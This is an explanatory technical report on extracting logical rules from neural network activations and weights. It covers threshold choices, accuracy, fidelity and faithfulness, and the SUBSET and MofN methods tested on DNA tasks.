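# Extracting logical rules from neural network activations, and why the rules often fail to match the network

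## What is rule extraction, and what would make the rules right?

Rule extraction means writing IF-THEN rules that describe what a trained neural network does. A network that classifies medical records as "disease" or "no disease" may contain thousands of numbers, from which a doctor would learn almost nothing about why a patient got one answer rather than the other. A short list of rules might help. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. These two goals conflict, since the full list of numbers reproduces the predictions perfectly but nobody can understand it.

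El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, some for networks built from expert knowledge. Interest then declined, but returned with the wider effort to understand neural networks. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, counted 132 methods. Most early methods dealt with small networks, but researchers have since applied rule extraction to larger ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, converted two language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT, into circuits of logical rules that sort tweets by emotion.

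Some people want rules so they can check a system that may have to be certified before it runs. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives autonomous driving and power grids as examples. Others want to explain a single output to the person it affects. Rules can also help people correct a model because, as Ciatto and colleagues note, they can expose kinds of input that the model gets wrong, or gets right in an unethical way. A rule about a network's internals can also be used to monitor the network as it runs, raising an alarm whenever a certain internal pattern appears.

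### From activations to rules

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, then adds the products and one more number, the bias, to get a total, z. It passes z through a fixed function, and the result is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and biases.

The two most important of these functions here are ReLU and the sigmoid. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any z to a value between 0 and 1. If a unit has weights 2 and −1, a bias of −0.5, and inputs 1 and 0.5, then z is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the activation is 1 with ReLU and about 0.73 with the sigmoid.

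Neural networks are hard to understand mainly because of their hidden units, which are the units between the input and the output. Craven explains that hidden units combine several input features, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. A concept that a person would recognize is often spread over many hidden units, and each of those units may help represent many concepts.

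Rule extraction begins by discarding most of the detail in an activation. A person or program picks a threshold and records only whether the activation is above it. The result is a binary symbol, a true-or-false statement such as "unit 7 is above 0.4". Many papers call it a predicate. A rule joins binary symbols into a condition and attaches an output to it: IF unit 7 is above 0.4 AND unit 9 is not above 0.1 THEN the network outputs "yes".

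Most extracted rules take one of two shapes. One is disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of several ANDs, such as IF (a AND NOT b) OR (c AND d) THEN "yes", where each letter stands for a binary symbol. Any yes-or-no function of binary symbols can be written this way by listing the combinations that give "yes" and joining them with OR. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) includes a DNF rule with three ANDs for one class in a medical dataset. One of the ANDs holds when feature 0 is above −269.8 but not above 186.8, and feature 1 is not above 58.7. These thresholds apply to input features, but rules over hidden activations have the same form.

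The other shape is the M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gives the example 2-of-{a, NOT b, c}, which in DNF is (a AND NOT b) OR (a AND c) OR (NOT b AND c). The M-of-N form is only a little shorter with three conditions, but a 5-of-10 rule expands to 252 AND terms of five conditions each.

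### A network with two hidden units

A network with two hidden units is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The first unit's activation, h1, lies between 0 and 1, like a sigmoid's. The second is a ReLU unit whose inputs keep its activation, h2, between 0 and 2. The output unit has weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −2, so the network outputs "yes" when 2·h1 + h2 exceeds 2 and "no" otherwise.

Now cut each activation in the middle of its range. This gives two binary symbols, "h1 is above 0.5" and "h2 is above 1". One rule that joins them is:

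IF h1 is above 0.5 AND h2 is above 1 THEN "yes".

Whenever both symbols are true, 2·h1 and h2 are each more than 1, so their sum is more than 2 and the network outputs "yes". The rule has no exceptions, so it meets Wurm's strict definition, in which a rule is a claim about every possible input and one counterexample would refute it.

The rule also leaves out many inputs. If h1 is 0.9 and h2 is 0.6, the sum is 2.4 and the network outputs "yes", but the rule does not apply because the second symbol is false. Rules that replace a network must give an output for every input, so people usually add a default, in this case "otherwise 'no'". With this default, the rule gives the wrong output here. Wurm lists four properties of an ideal set of rules: it is always correct about the network, it covers every input, it is small, and an efficient algorithm can find it. Without the default, the rule is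 correct and small but does not cover every input. Adding the default extends the rule to every input but makes it wrong for some of them.

### Looking inside the network, or only querying it

One could extract rules from this network without looking at h1 or h2, by feeding it inputs, recording the outputs, and looking for rules that connect the two. Methods that work this way are called pedagogical, and they make up nearly half of those Ciatto and colleagues surveyed. A classic example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, which builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input. When TREPAN has too few examples to choose the next test well, it generates new inputs and labels them with the network's outputs. Because it never uses the network's weights or activations, it would work equally well on other kinds of models.

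Decompositional methods examine the network's hidden units. Huynh's *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation* describes a typical sequence. After training, a program divides each hidden unit's activations into intervals. It finds rules that lead from those intervals to the output, then rules that lead from the input to the intervals. Finally, it substitutes one set into the other to produce rules that run from input to output. Other methods leave the rules in terms of hidden units. For instance, the tool *Prophecy* (2025) can express its rules in terms of which neurons are on or off, and can optionally try to prove them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list a mixed class, called eclectic, whose methods examine the hidden units but extract rules directly from input to output.

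The rest of this report covers decompositional methods, which can connect an output to particular parts of the network, unlike methods that use only inputs and outputs. They have a serious practical drawback. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) wrote that the methods existing at the time either handled only single-layer networks or became intractable as the network or the data grew.

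Rules about hidden units, however, don't necessarily describe how the network works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes a similar point about probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations. A probe, like a rule, can show that a layer contains some information without showing how the network uses it to produce an output.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

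People can mean three things when they call extracted rules right. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. Faithfulness is whether the rules reflect how the network reaches its output.

A rule's accuracy can be completely different from its fidelity. Here are four inputs to the two-unit network, with the outputs of the AND rule above and of a second rule that replaces AND with OR. Both rules default to "no".

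| h1 | h2 | 2·h1 + h2 | Network | Correct answer | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | no | no | no | no |

The AND rule has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 50%, while the OR rule has an accuracy of 50% and a fidelity of 100%. The AND rule is therefore better for answering the question, and the OR rule is better for describing the network. Both scores also depend on the choice of inputs. With inputs that spread h1 and h2 evenly and independently over their ranges, each rule has a fidelity of 75%.

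Real results are less extreme, but they show the same gap. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of the test examples and the extracted tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. Because there are only two classes, whenever the network and the tree disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. So the tree alone was right on about 5.7% of the examples, and the network alone on about 8.7%. The two accuracies differ by only three points, so comparing them would miss most of the disagreement.

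Rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network because they make the same mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022) reports that the full list of rules from its method, which breaks a network down completely into rules, has the same test accuracy as the network.

Some researchers do not want the extracted rules to reproduce the network's mistakes. Li and colleagues fitted their circuits only on training tweets that the original network, BERT, classified correctly. BERT got about 17% of its training tweets wrong, and they argue that a small circuit that copied those errors would use some of its few distinctions on decisions that do not carry over to new tweets. The better of the circuit's two versions classified 70.0% of test tweets correctly, compared with 77.8% for BERT. This is a sensible way to build a replacement that takes little compute, but a poor way to find out what is wrong with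 BERT, because the fitting leaves out the errors an investigator would most want to see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a model's incorrect predictions should be as interpretable as its correct ones, and that the correct answers should therefore play no part in judging whether an interpretation is faithful.

Faithfulness is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A rule can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose h2 is exactly twice h1 in all the available data. Then 2·h1 + h2 equals 4·h1, and the network outputs "yes" exactly when h1 is above 0.5. The rule "IF h1 is above 0.5 THEN yes" has 100% fidelity on this data, even though it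 leaves out h2, which supplies half of the sum. The rule "IF h2 is above 1 THEN yes" also has 100% fidelity, as do the AND rule and the OR rule. The network computes a weighted sum of h1 and h2, which none of these four rules describes.

The difference matters when someone acts on a rule. An engineer who wanted to prevent a "yes" might believe the rule about h1 and lower h1 to 0.4. On an input where h2 is 1.8, the sum would still be 2.6, and the network would still output "yes".

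In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule that cites race. A judge who took that rule for the original model's reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model explicitly uses race. Rudin proposes calling such approximations summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

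If the rules and the network give different outputs for an input, the rules cannot fully explain how the network handled that input. But rules can match the network's outputs while using a different reasoning process, as in the example where h2 is twice h1. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature connects fidelity with faithfulness by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, though they do not endorse this assumption.

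No one can look up a network's reasoning and compare it with the rules. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers judge faithfulness through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and validating them remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every interpretation to fail somewhere, because an approximation loses information by definition, and they would rather ask how faithful an interpretation is than whether it is faithful. By that standard, the rule about h1 is partly faithful, because raising h1 does push the network toward "yes", but the rule misses that raising h2 does too.

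## How is a real-valued activation turned into a binary symbol?

The rules for the two-unit network use the midpoint of each unit's activation range as the threshold. This is one of several common choices, and other thresholds would have produced different symbols. In the table, a is one unit's activation for one input.

| Choice of threshold | The symbol is true when |
|---|---|
| Zero | a > 0 |
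| Midpoint | a > (lowest possible value + highest possible value) / 2 |
| Top quantile | a is among the largest 5% (or another fixed share) of the unit's recorded activations |
| Mean and standard deviation | a > mean + k × standard deviation, for some chosen k |
| Most information | a > t, where t is the cut that best separates the classes |
| Clusters | a lies in a certain interval, with one symbol for each interval |

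### What each threshold assumes

Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU unit, because a unit at 0 adds nothing to the next layer. People often use the same threshold for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large dictionary, leaving the rest at 0. This threshold assumes that all positive activations mean the same thing, whether they are 0.01 or 10. But many SAE features are interpretable only at high activations, according to Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They instead train autoencoders whose features can only be 0 or 1.

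A threshold of zero is harder to justify in recent language models, most of which replace ReLU with smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU. These return a small negative number when a unit's total, z, is slightly negative, so the unit still affects the next layer even though the threshold would label it "off". In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) picked the units in each layer whose values of z departed furthest from a bell curve, and set only the negative values to 0. Doing this to 2% of units doubled the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doing it to 1% made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

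The midpoint threshold is 0.5 for a sigmoid unit and 0 for a tanh unit, whose activation runs from −1 to 1. This choice relies on the unit saturating, meaning that its activations gather near the two ends of the range. If a sigmoid unit's activations all lie between 0.6 and 0.9, the symbol is true for every input and carries no information.

A quantile threshold avoids that problem by making the symbol true for a fixed share of inputs. This is appropriate only if the feature the unit detects is present in about that share of inputs. If 20% of images contain cats, a perfect cat detector with a top-5% threshold will give a false symbol for three-quarters of the cat images.

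In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations in a layer as "on" for each token (a word or piece of a word). This method adapts to differences in scale between layers. In Qwen 3 models, the smallest activation counted as "on" grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so no single threshold would suit the whole model. However, a unit's symbol can change even when its own activation stays the same, because the symbol also depends on the other units' activations.

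Sawant and Krejčí describe how NeSyFOLD, a method for extracting rules from image classifiers, sets a threshold using the mean and standard deviation of the activations. If activations follow a bell curve, about 16% of them exceed a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, so it is effectively a quantile threshold. But a few very large activations can raise it too far. With five activations of 0, four of 1 and one of 20, the threshold is 8.3, and the four 1s count as "off" along with the 0s.

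None of these thresholds depends on the classes that the rules are meant to predict. Information gain does. It measures how much a cut reduces uncertainty about the class:

gain(t) = H(all inputs) − share above t × H(inputs above t) − share at or below t × H(inputs at or below t)

Here H is the entropy of the classes in a group of inputs. With two classes, it is 0 bits if the whole group belongs to one class and 1 bit if the group is evenly split. The decision-tree program C4.5 chooses cuts with a measure based on information gain. *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017) describes two methods, CRED and DeepRED, that build decision trees on hidden activations. The tree builder picks thresholds as it adds splits, so one unit may get several thresholds and another none.

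Judging each unit separately by information gain can miss units that are useful only in combination. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two units is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Each unit alone has an information gain of 0, although the two together determine the output.

Clustering gives a unit more than two states. The usual algorithm, k-means, assigns each activation to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its activations, and repeats. The user has to choose k, and the algorithm returns k clusters even if the activations form a single group. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, note that earlier work on vision models used the same number of clusters throughout.

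### Scoring a threshold by its purity

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, choose thresholds with a simpler score, which they call purity:

purity(t) = (class members with a ≥ t) / (all class members) + (non-members with a < t) / (all non-members)

Purity ranges from 0 to 2, and a threshold that separates the class perfectly scores 2. A useless threshold scores 1. For example, if t is below every activation, all class members are above it and no non-members are below it, so the score is 1 + 0 = 1. For each unit and class, Geng and colleagues search for the threshold with the highest purity. They then keep the highest-scoring units for each class.

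For example, suppose a ReLU unit has these activations on ten inputs:

- Four class members: 0.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6
- Six non-members: 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8

Here are the scores of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Members at or above | Non-members below | Purity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 1.00 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 0.17 bits |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 1.00 + 0.83 = 1.83 | 0.61 bits |
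| 1.8 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75 | 0.56 bits |

The first threshold splits the inputs the same way as "above zero". The third is close to the mean plus one standard deviation. The midpoint of the observed range, 1.3, and a top-30% threshold would both split the inputs the same way as 1.8, because no activation lies between 0.8 and 1.9. Someone looking only at the activations would probably put the threshold in that gap. But both scores are better at 0.5, because that threshold also includes the class member at 0.7, although it adds one non-member at 0.8.

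Purity and information gain can disagree when a class is rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 inputs belong to the class, a low threshold might turn the symbol on for all 10 members and 100 non-members, while a high one turns it on for 7 members and no non-members. The low threshold has higher purity (1.90 against 1.70), but the high one has higher information gain (0.051 bits against 0.032). Purity gives members and non-members equal weight, however many there are of each. With the low threshold, only 10 of the 110 inputs that turn the symbol on belong to the class, so the symbol alone is a weak basis for a rule.

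Purity also misses units whose activations are lower for the class than for everything else. Even if such a unit separates the class perfectly, its best purity is 1, the same as a useless unit's. This may help explain why few of Geng and colleagues' final rules contain a NOT. They take this as a sign that units respond to particular patterns instead of suppressing irrelevant ones. But their selection favors units that are high for the class, so we would expect few NOTs even if that interpretation were wrong.

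### Choosing the layer, the units and the pooling

Before setting a threshold, researchers have to choose which activations to binarize, and the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Geng and colleagues extracted rules from each of the six layers of a DistilBERT model that sorts tweets into four emotions. From the first layer to the last, average purity rose from 1.1, which is barely better than useless, to 1.8, and the accuracy of the rules rose from 39% to 81%.

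The last layer is not always best. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used SAE features from Gemma 2 models for tasks such as detecting toxic text, and middle layers usually gave slightly better results than early or late ones. The difference is probably due to training, since the DistilBERT model had learned to classify these emotions, whereas Gemma 2's last layers prepare a prediction of the next token. A last-layer symbol in a classifier may also represent little more than the answer, which helps rules match the outputs but reveals little about the steps before them.

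The next choice is which units to use. The simplest option is the network's own neurons, which require no further training. SAE features are often easier to interpret, but they belong to a second network. A third option is a probe, which has a natural threshold at the point where it assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no". But a probe is trained on labeled examples, so it can find only concepts that someone has labeled.

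Which option works best depends on the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. When they used the most promising neuron or feature for each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, neurons did slightly better on average in all eight models. But when they tested 1,500 common two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for the chosen neuron.

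In many language models, each neuron also needs to be split by sign, because its activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative or strongly positive. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that, depending on the sign, the neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running total or subtracts it. The two signs can correspond to unrelated content. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that reaches +2.76 on computer code with comparison and negation operators, and −4.53 on a sentence with the phrase "it wasn't until 1817". A threshold on the activation's size alone would merge the two. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

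The last decision is how to pool activations, or combine them across different places in the input. In an image network, each unit, or kernel, produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. *ERIC* (2020) reduces each grid to a single true-or-false value, with a separate threshold for every kernel. NeSyFOLD applies its threshold to the norm of the grid, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. A grid with a single 3 and a grid with nine 1s, each with 0 everywhere else, both have a norm of 3, so a strong response in one place and a weak response in many can produce the same symbol.

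For text, the symbol's value also depends on how activations are combined across tokens and where the threshold is set. Gallifant and colleagues sum each feature's activations over all tokens, and their formula makes the symbol true if the total exceeds 1 (elsewhere they describe the threshold as zero). Under this formula, a feature with an activation of 0.1 on 15 tokens makes its symbol true, while a feature with an activation of 0.9 on one token and zero on the rest makes its symbol false. Taking the maximum activation and using a threshold of 0.5 would reverse both results.

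Taking the maximum over tokens makes a feature more likely to count as active in longer texts, since every extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. If a feature exceeds its threshold at random on 1% of tokens, its maximum over a 100-token text will exceed the threshold about 63% of the time. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features in language models, notes that the words "you" and "I" can occur several times in a sample, so taking the maximum makes a feature count as active in more samples.

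The threshold and the pooling method can also interact. When Gallifant and colleagues summed all the features and turned the totals into binary symbols, they got better classification than with either a probe on the model's activations or a word-count method. But turning features into binary symbols could make the results worse when they kept only the strongest features for each token.

### Do the activations form two clumps?

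Reducing a unit to two states makes sense if its activations form two separate clumps with few values in between. Any threshold in the gap then assigns nearly every input the same symbol as any other threshold there would, and discards only the variation within each clump. If the activations are spread broadly instead, a threshold separates some inputs with almost identical activations and groups together others with very different ones. A histogram of the unit's activations usually shows which case applies.

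González and colleagues tested the effect of forcing activations into two clumps. They trained tanh networks to reproduce 20 logical functions exactly, then retrained some of them with a penalty that pushed activations toward −1 or 1. They also removed many connections from some networks to make the rules simpler. Then they extracted rules twice, once with any thresholds C4.5 chose and once with the midpoint, 0, as the only threshold.

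Using only the midpoint caused no significant loss of accuracy in networks with both changes, but accuracy clearly fell in networks that had lost connections without the push toward −1 and 1. González and colleagues suggest that removing connections concentrates the network's logic in fewer units, so each unit needs more than two states.

The midpoint also caused no significant loss in the original networks, but these were a favorable case because both the inputs and the target functions were true-or-false. Even the retrained networks did not always have two-state units. In one of them, C4.5 gave a hidden unit two thresholds and produced a rule that held when the activation was above 0.88 or at most −0.99.

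Activations in large language models rarely split so cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a typical neuron's activations have a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, with no gap between them, so the boundary between "on" and "off" is a matter of choice. The tails still matter. When they kept only the largest activations in each layer and trained a simple linear correction, the resulting model matched the original's predictions better than one built from transcoders.

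Some units have activations that form several clusters, but zero can be the wrong place to divide them. The units that Kong and colleagues studied often had more than one peak among their negative activations. A threshold between those peaks would capture a distinction that a threshold at zero misses.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in the search for neurons that respond to particular languages. Earlier methods counted how often a neuron was above zero in each language. If a neuron's activations are around 1 for French and around 3 for Japanese, "above zero" is true for both, although a threshold of 2 would separate them. The new method instead compares the full distributions of activations using the overlap coefficient:

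overlap = ∫ min(p(a), q(a)) da

Here p and q are the distributions for two languages. The overlap is 0 if they share no values and 1 if they are identical. The researchers tested the neurons this method selected in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the neurons' activations with averages from other languages. On Wikipedia text, this damaged predictions in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as doing the same to neurons chosen by one of the earlier methods. The contrast was sharpest for English, where replacing the activations of the earlier methods' neurons did no measurable damage.

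If p describes a class and q describes everything else, no threshold can have a purity above 2 minus the overlap. An overlap of 0.6, for example, limits purity to 1.4.

### Neurons with different meanings in different ranges

A neuron may also mean one thing at high activations and something else at moderate ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons and asked it which neuron another excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the highest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. A high threshold can therefore give a symbol a clearer meaning, but only by treating the neuron's moderate activations as "off".

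Haider and colleagues propose giving each concept its own range of activations instead. They record a neuron's activations on texts about a concept and take the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. For one neuron in a Llama model, news stories near the middle of the science and technology range were about microchips, while those near the top also involved business and those near the bottom mixed in sports and world news.

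A single threshold cannot isolate the middle of a neuron's range. If a class's activations fall there and those of the other inputs split evenly above and below, the best possible purity is 1.5. The rule needs two thresholds, as in "unit 7 is above 0.6 AND unit 7 is not above 1.4".

Such ranges work well only if the concepts' activations are far enough apart. If two concepts' activations have the same standard deviation, their ranges overlap unless the means are more than five standard deviations apart. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited, but their measurements vary widely. For a BERT model trained on a 14-class task, 86% of the comparisons between two concepts showed an overlap below 25%. For a Llama model used without fine-tuning on an emotion task, only 4% did, and 42% showed an overlap above 75%.

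They also tested the ranges by trying to erase one concept without harming others. In a GPT-2 model that classifies news, setting half of the neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target class and 16 on the other classes. Setting those neurons to zero only when their activations fell in the target's range lowered accuracy by 85 points on the target class but only 6 on the others. In the Llama model, zeroing by range still lowered accuracy on the other news classes by 48 points, compared with 66 when the neurons were always set to zero.

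## How can rules be read off a network's weights?

Setting thresholds from recorded activations requires running the network on many inputs. Some methods from the early 1990s worked mainly from the network's weights instead. They relied on the fact that a unit whose inputs and output can only be 0 or 1 is already a logical rule.

Such a unit adds up the weights of its true inputs and outputs 1, or fires, if the total reaches a fixed bound. (A bound of 10 is the same as a bias of −10.) Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give an example with three inputs. The unit fires when

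1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

If C is false, the unit fires if either A or B is true. If C is true, it subtracts 1.05, so the unit fires only if both A and B are true. The rule is therefore IF (NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B) THEN the unit fires, and it is correct for all eight possible inputs.

Removing the negative weight makes the rule simpler. Because −1.05·C equals 1.05·(NOT C) − 1.05, the condition becomes 1.15·A + 0.95·B + 1.05·(NOT C) ≥ 1.57. No single weight reaches 1.57, but any two add up to more than that, so the rule is 2-of-{A, B, NOT C}. The differences between the three weights don't affect when the unit fires. The translation also works in reverse. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that an M-of-N rule is equivalent to a unit with weights of 0 or 1 and a bound of M.

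### Listing every sufficient set of inputs

The most direct way to find a unit's rule is to look for sets of inputs that guarantee it will fire, whatever the other inputs are. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this approach SUBSET. A simple version checks single inputs, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on. The program turns each sufficient set into an AND of its inputs and deletes any AND that contains a shorter one.

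In their example, inputs B, C and D have equal positive weights, and E has a negative weight of the same size. The search finds five sufficient sets: the four ways of choosing three conditions from B, C, D and NOT E, and the set of all four. It then deletes the four-condition set, leaving four rules that together mean 3-of-{B, C, D, NOT E}.

Each extra input doubles the number of possible sets, so a unit with 20 inputs has about a million. The extracted rule can also be very long. In DNF, a 10-of-20 rule needs 184,756 ANDs of ten conditions each. A better search algorithm would not shorten this list, because each AND is the only one that covers the input where exactly its own ten conditions are true, so removing any of them would make the rule wrong.

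Practical programs therefore limit the search and miss some of the cases in which a unit fires. Towell and Shavlik describe an early program by Saito and Nakano that allowed at most four conditions per rule. It still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's version limits the number of sets per unit instead, and extracted more than 300 rules for each of two DNA tasks.

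### Networks that start out as rules

Towell and Shavlik wanted to use neural networks to improve rules that experts had already written. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) explains that their system, KBANN, first turns the rules into a network. Facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. Each condition in a rule becomes a link with a large weight. At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules.

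KBANN then adds links with weights near zero between neighboring layers, so that training can pick up conditions the experts left out. Training usually makes the network more accurate than the original rules, but also much harder to read. The last stage turns the trained network back into rules.

This stage assumes that every unit's activation is close to 0 or 1, so each link passes on either its full weight or nothing. It also assumes that training does not greatly change what the units mean. If a hidden unit started out as the expert's concept "minus 35 region", the extracted rules can keep that name for it.

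### From weights to an M-of-N rule

The method that Towell and Shavlik developed, called NofM in 1991 and MofN in 1993, treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. What matters is then how many of them are true, and the program does not have to list every combination. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a unit Z that has seven inputs and a bound of 10.9. The weights of A, C and F are near 6.1, and those of B, D, E and G are near 1.1. The method has six steps:

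1. **Group the links.** The program keeps merging the closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. Z ends up with two groups.
2. **Average each group.** A, C and F now all have a weight of 6.1, and the other four inputs have a weight of 1.1.
3. **Remove groups that make no difference.** For Z, this removes the group with the small weights.
4. **Retrain the biases.** The program holds the weights fixed and adjusts the biases, using a steeper sigmoid so that units are more nearly on or off. Z needs no adjustment.
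5. **Write each unit as a rule.** Z becomes IF 6.1 × (the number of true inputs among A, C and F) > 10.9 THEN Z.
6. **Simplify.** One true input gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes IF 2-of-{A, C, F} THEN Z.

It may seem risky to drop four of the seven inputs in step 3, but for this unit it is safe. Together the small weights can add at most 4 × 1.1 = 4.4, which is never enough to change the result:

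| True inputs among A, C and F | Total with no small inputs true | Total with all four true | Does Z fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | Never |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | Never |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | Always |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | Always |

The margin is narrow enough that a fifth small input would raise the 10.5 in the second row to 11.6, and Z could then fire with only one of A, C and F true.

Most units are less tidy than Z, so the program also uses a heuristic. For each training example, it sets each group's contribution to zero in turn. It then removes the groups that were not needed for any example. The method therefore depends partly on the training data, and a removed group might still matter for other inputs.

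When several groups remain, the last step can produce more than one rule. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that fires when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

This happens if two of the first group are true, if one of the first and two of the second are true, or if all of the second are true. These three rules would take 19 ANDs in DNF. If a unit would need more than five rules, the program leaves it as a weighted sum.

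If the units really are either on or off, steps 5 and 6 lose nothing. Any difference between the rules and the original network then comes from the first four steps, which change the network. But the method is much faster than SUBSET, because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

### Results on two DNA tasks

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two tasks from molecular biology. The first was recognizing promoters, the same problem that Craven and Shavlik later used for TREPAN. The 106 examples, half of them promoters, were each a sequence of 57 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). The experts' starting rules classified none of the examples as promoters, so they were right on 50% of them.

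The second task was finding splice junctions, the boundaries between stretches of DNA that a cell keeps when making a protein and stretches that it cuts out. It had three classes and 1,000 examples, and the starting rules classified 61% of them correctly. For both tasks, Towell and Shavlik split the examples into ten parts, tested on each part after training on the other nine (ten-fold cross-validation), and repeated the procedure ten times.

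On test examples, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks, with no statistically significant difference on either task. The SUBSET rules were significantly less accurate than the MofN rules on both tasks. For promoters, the MofN rules were also more accurate than the rules from two methods that don't use a network: C4.5, which produces decision-tree rules, and EITHER, which edits the experts' rules directly. For splice junctions, C4.5 was about as accurate as MofN.

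The promoter task may suit M-of-N rules especially well, because a protein can attach to DNA at several sites and promoter activity can occur if enough of these bonds form. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that they would need a broader range of tasks to show that the method works generally.

MofN also extracted only nine rules from a promoter network with 3,000 links, compared with an average of 322 for SUBSET. Five of the nine still contain numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". The simpler rules are easy to read. One requires at least three of five named nucleotides in a region that starts 37 positions before the gene, whereas the experts' rules for that region required every named nucleotide to match.

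The rules MofN extracted also leave out "conformation", a condition about the twist of the DNA that the experts had considered necessary. The rules from SUBSET and EITHER leave it out too, which suggests that it was unimportant for these examples.

### Rules that are more accurate than their network

In an earlier round of tests, the extracted rules were more accurate than the networks on new examples. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction reduces overfitting, where a network learns accidental patterns in its training examples. Many of these patterns may depend on small weights, which the method removes.

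Two main pieces of evidence suggest that the rules were more accurate than the networks because the networks overfit. Changing the training to reduce overfitting improved the networks but left the rules about the same, and the rules' advantage was no longer statistically significant. The rules also lost less accuracy than the networks between training examples and test examples.

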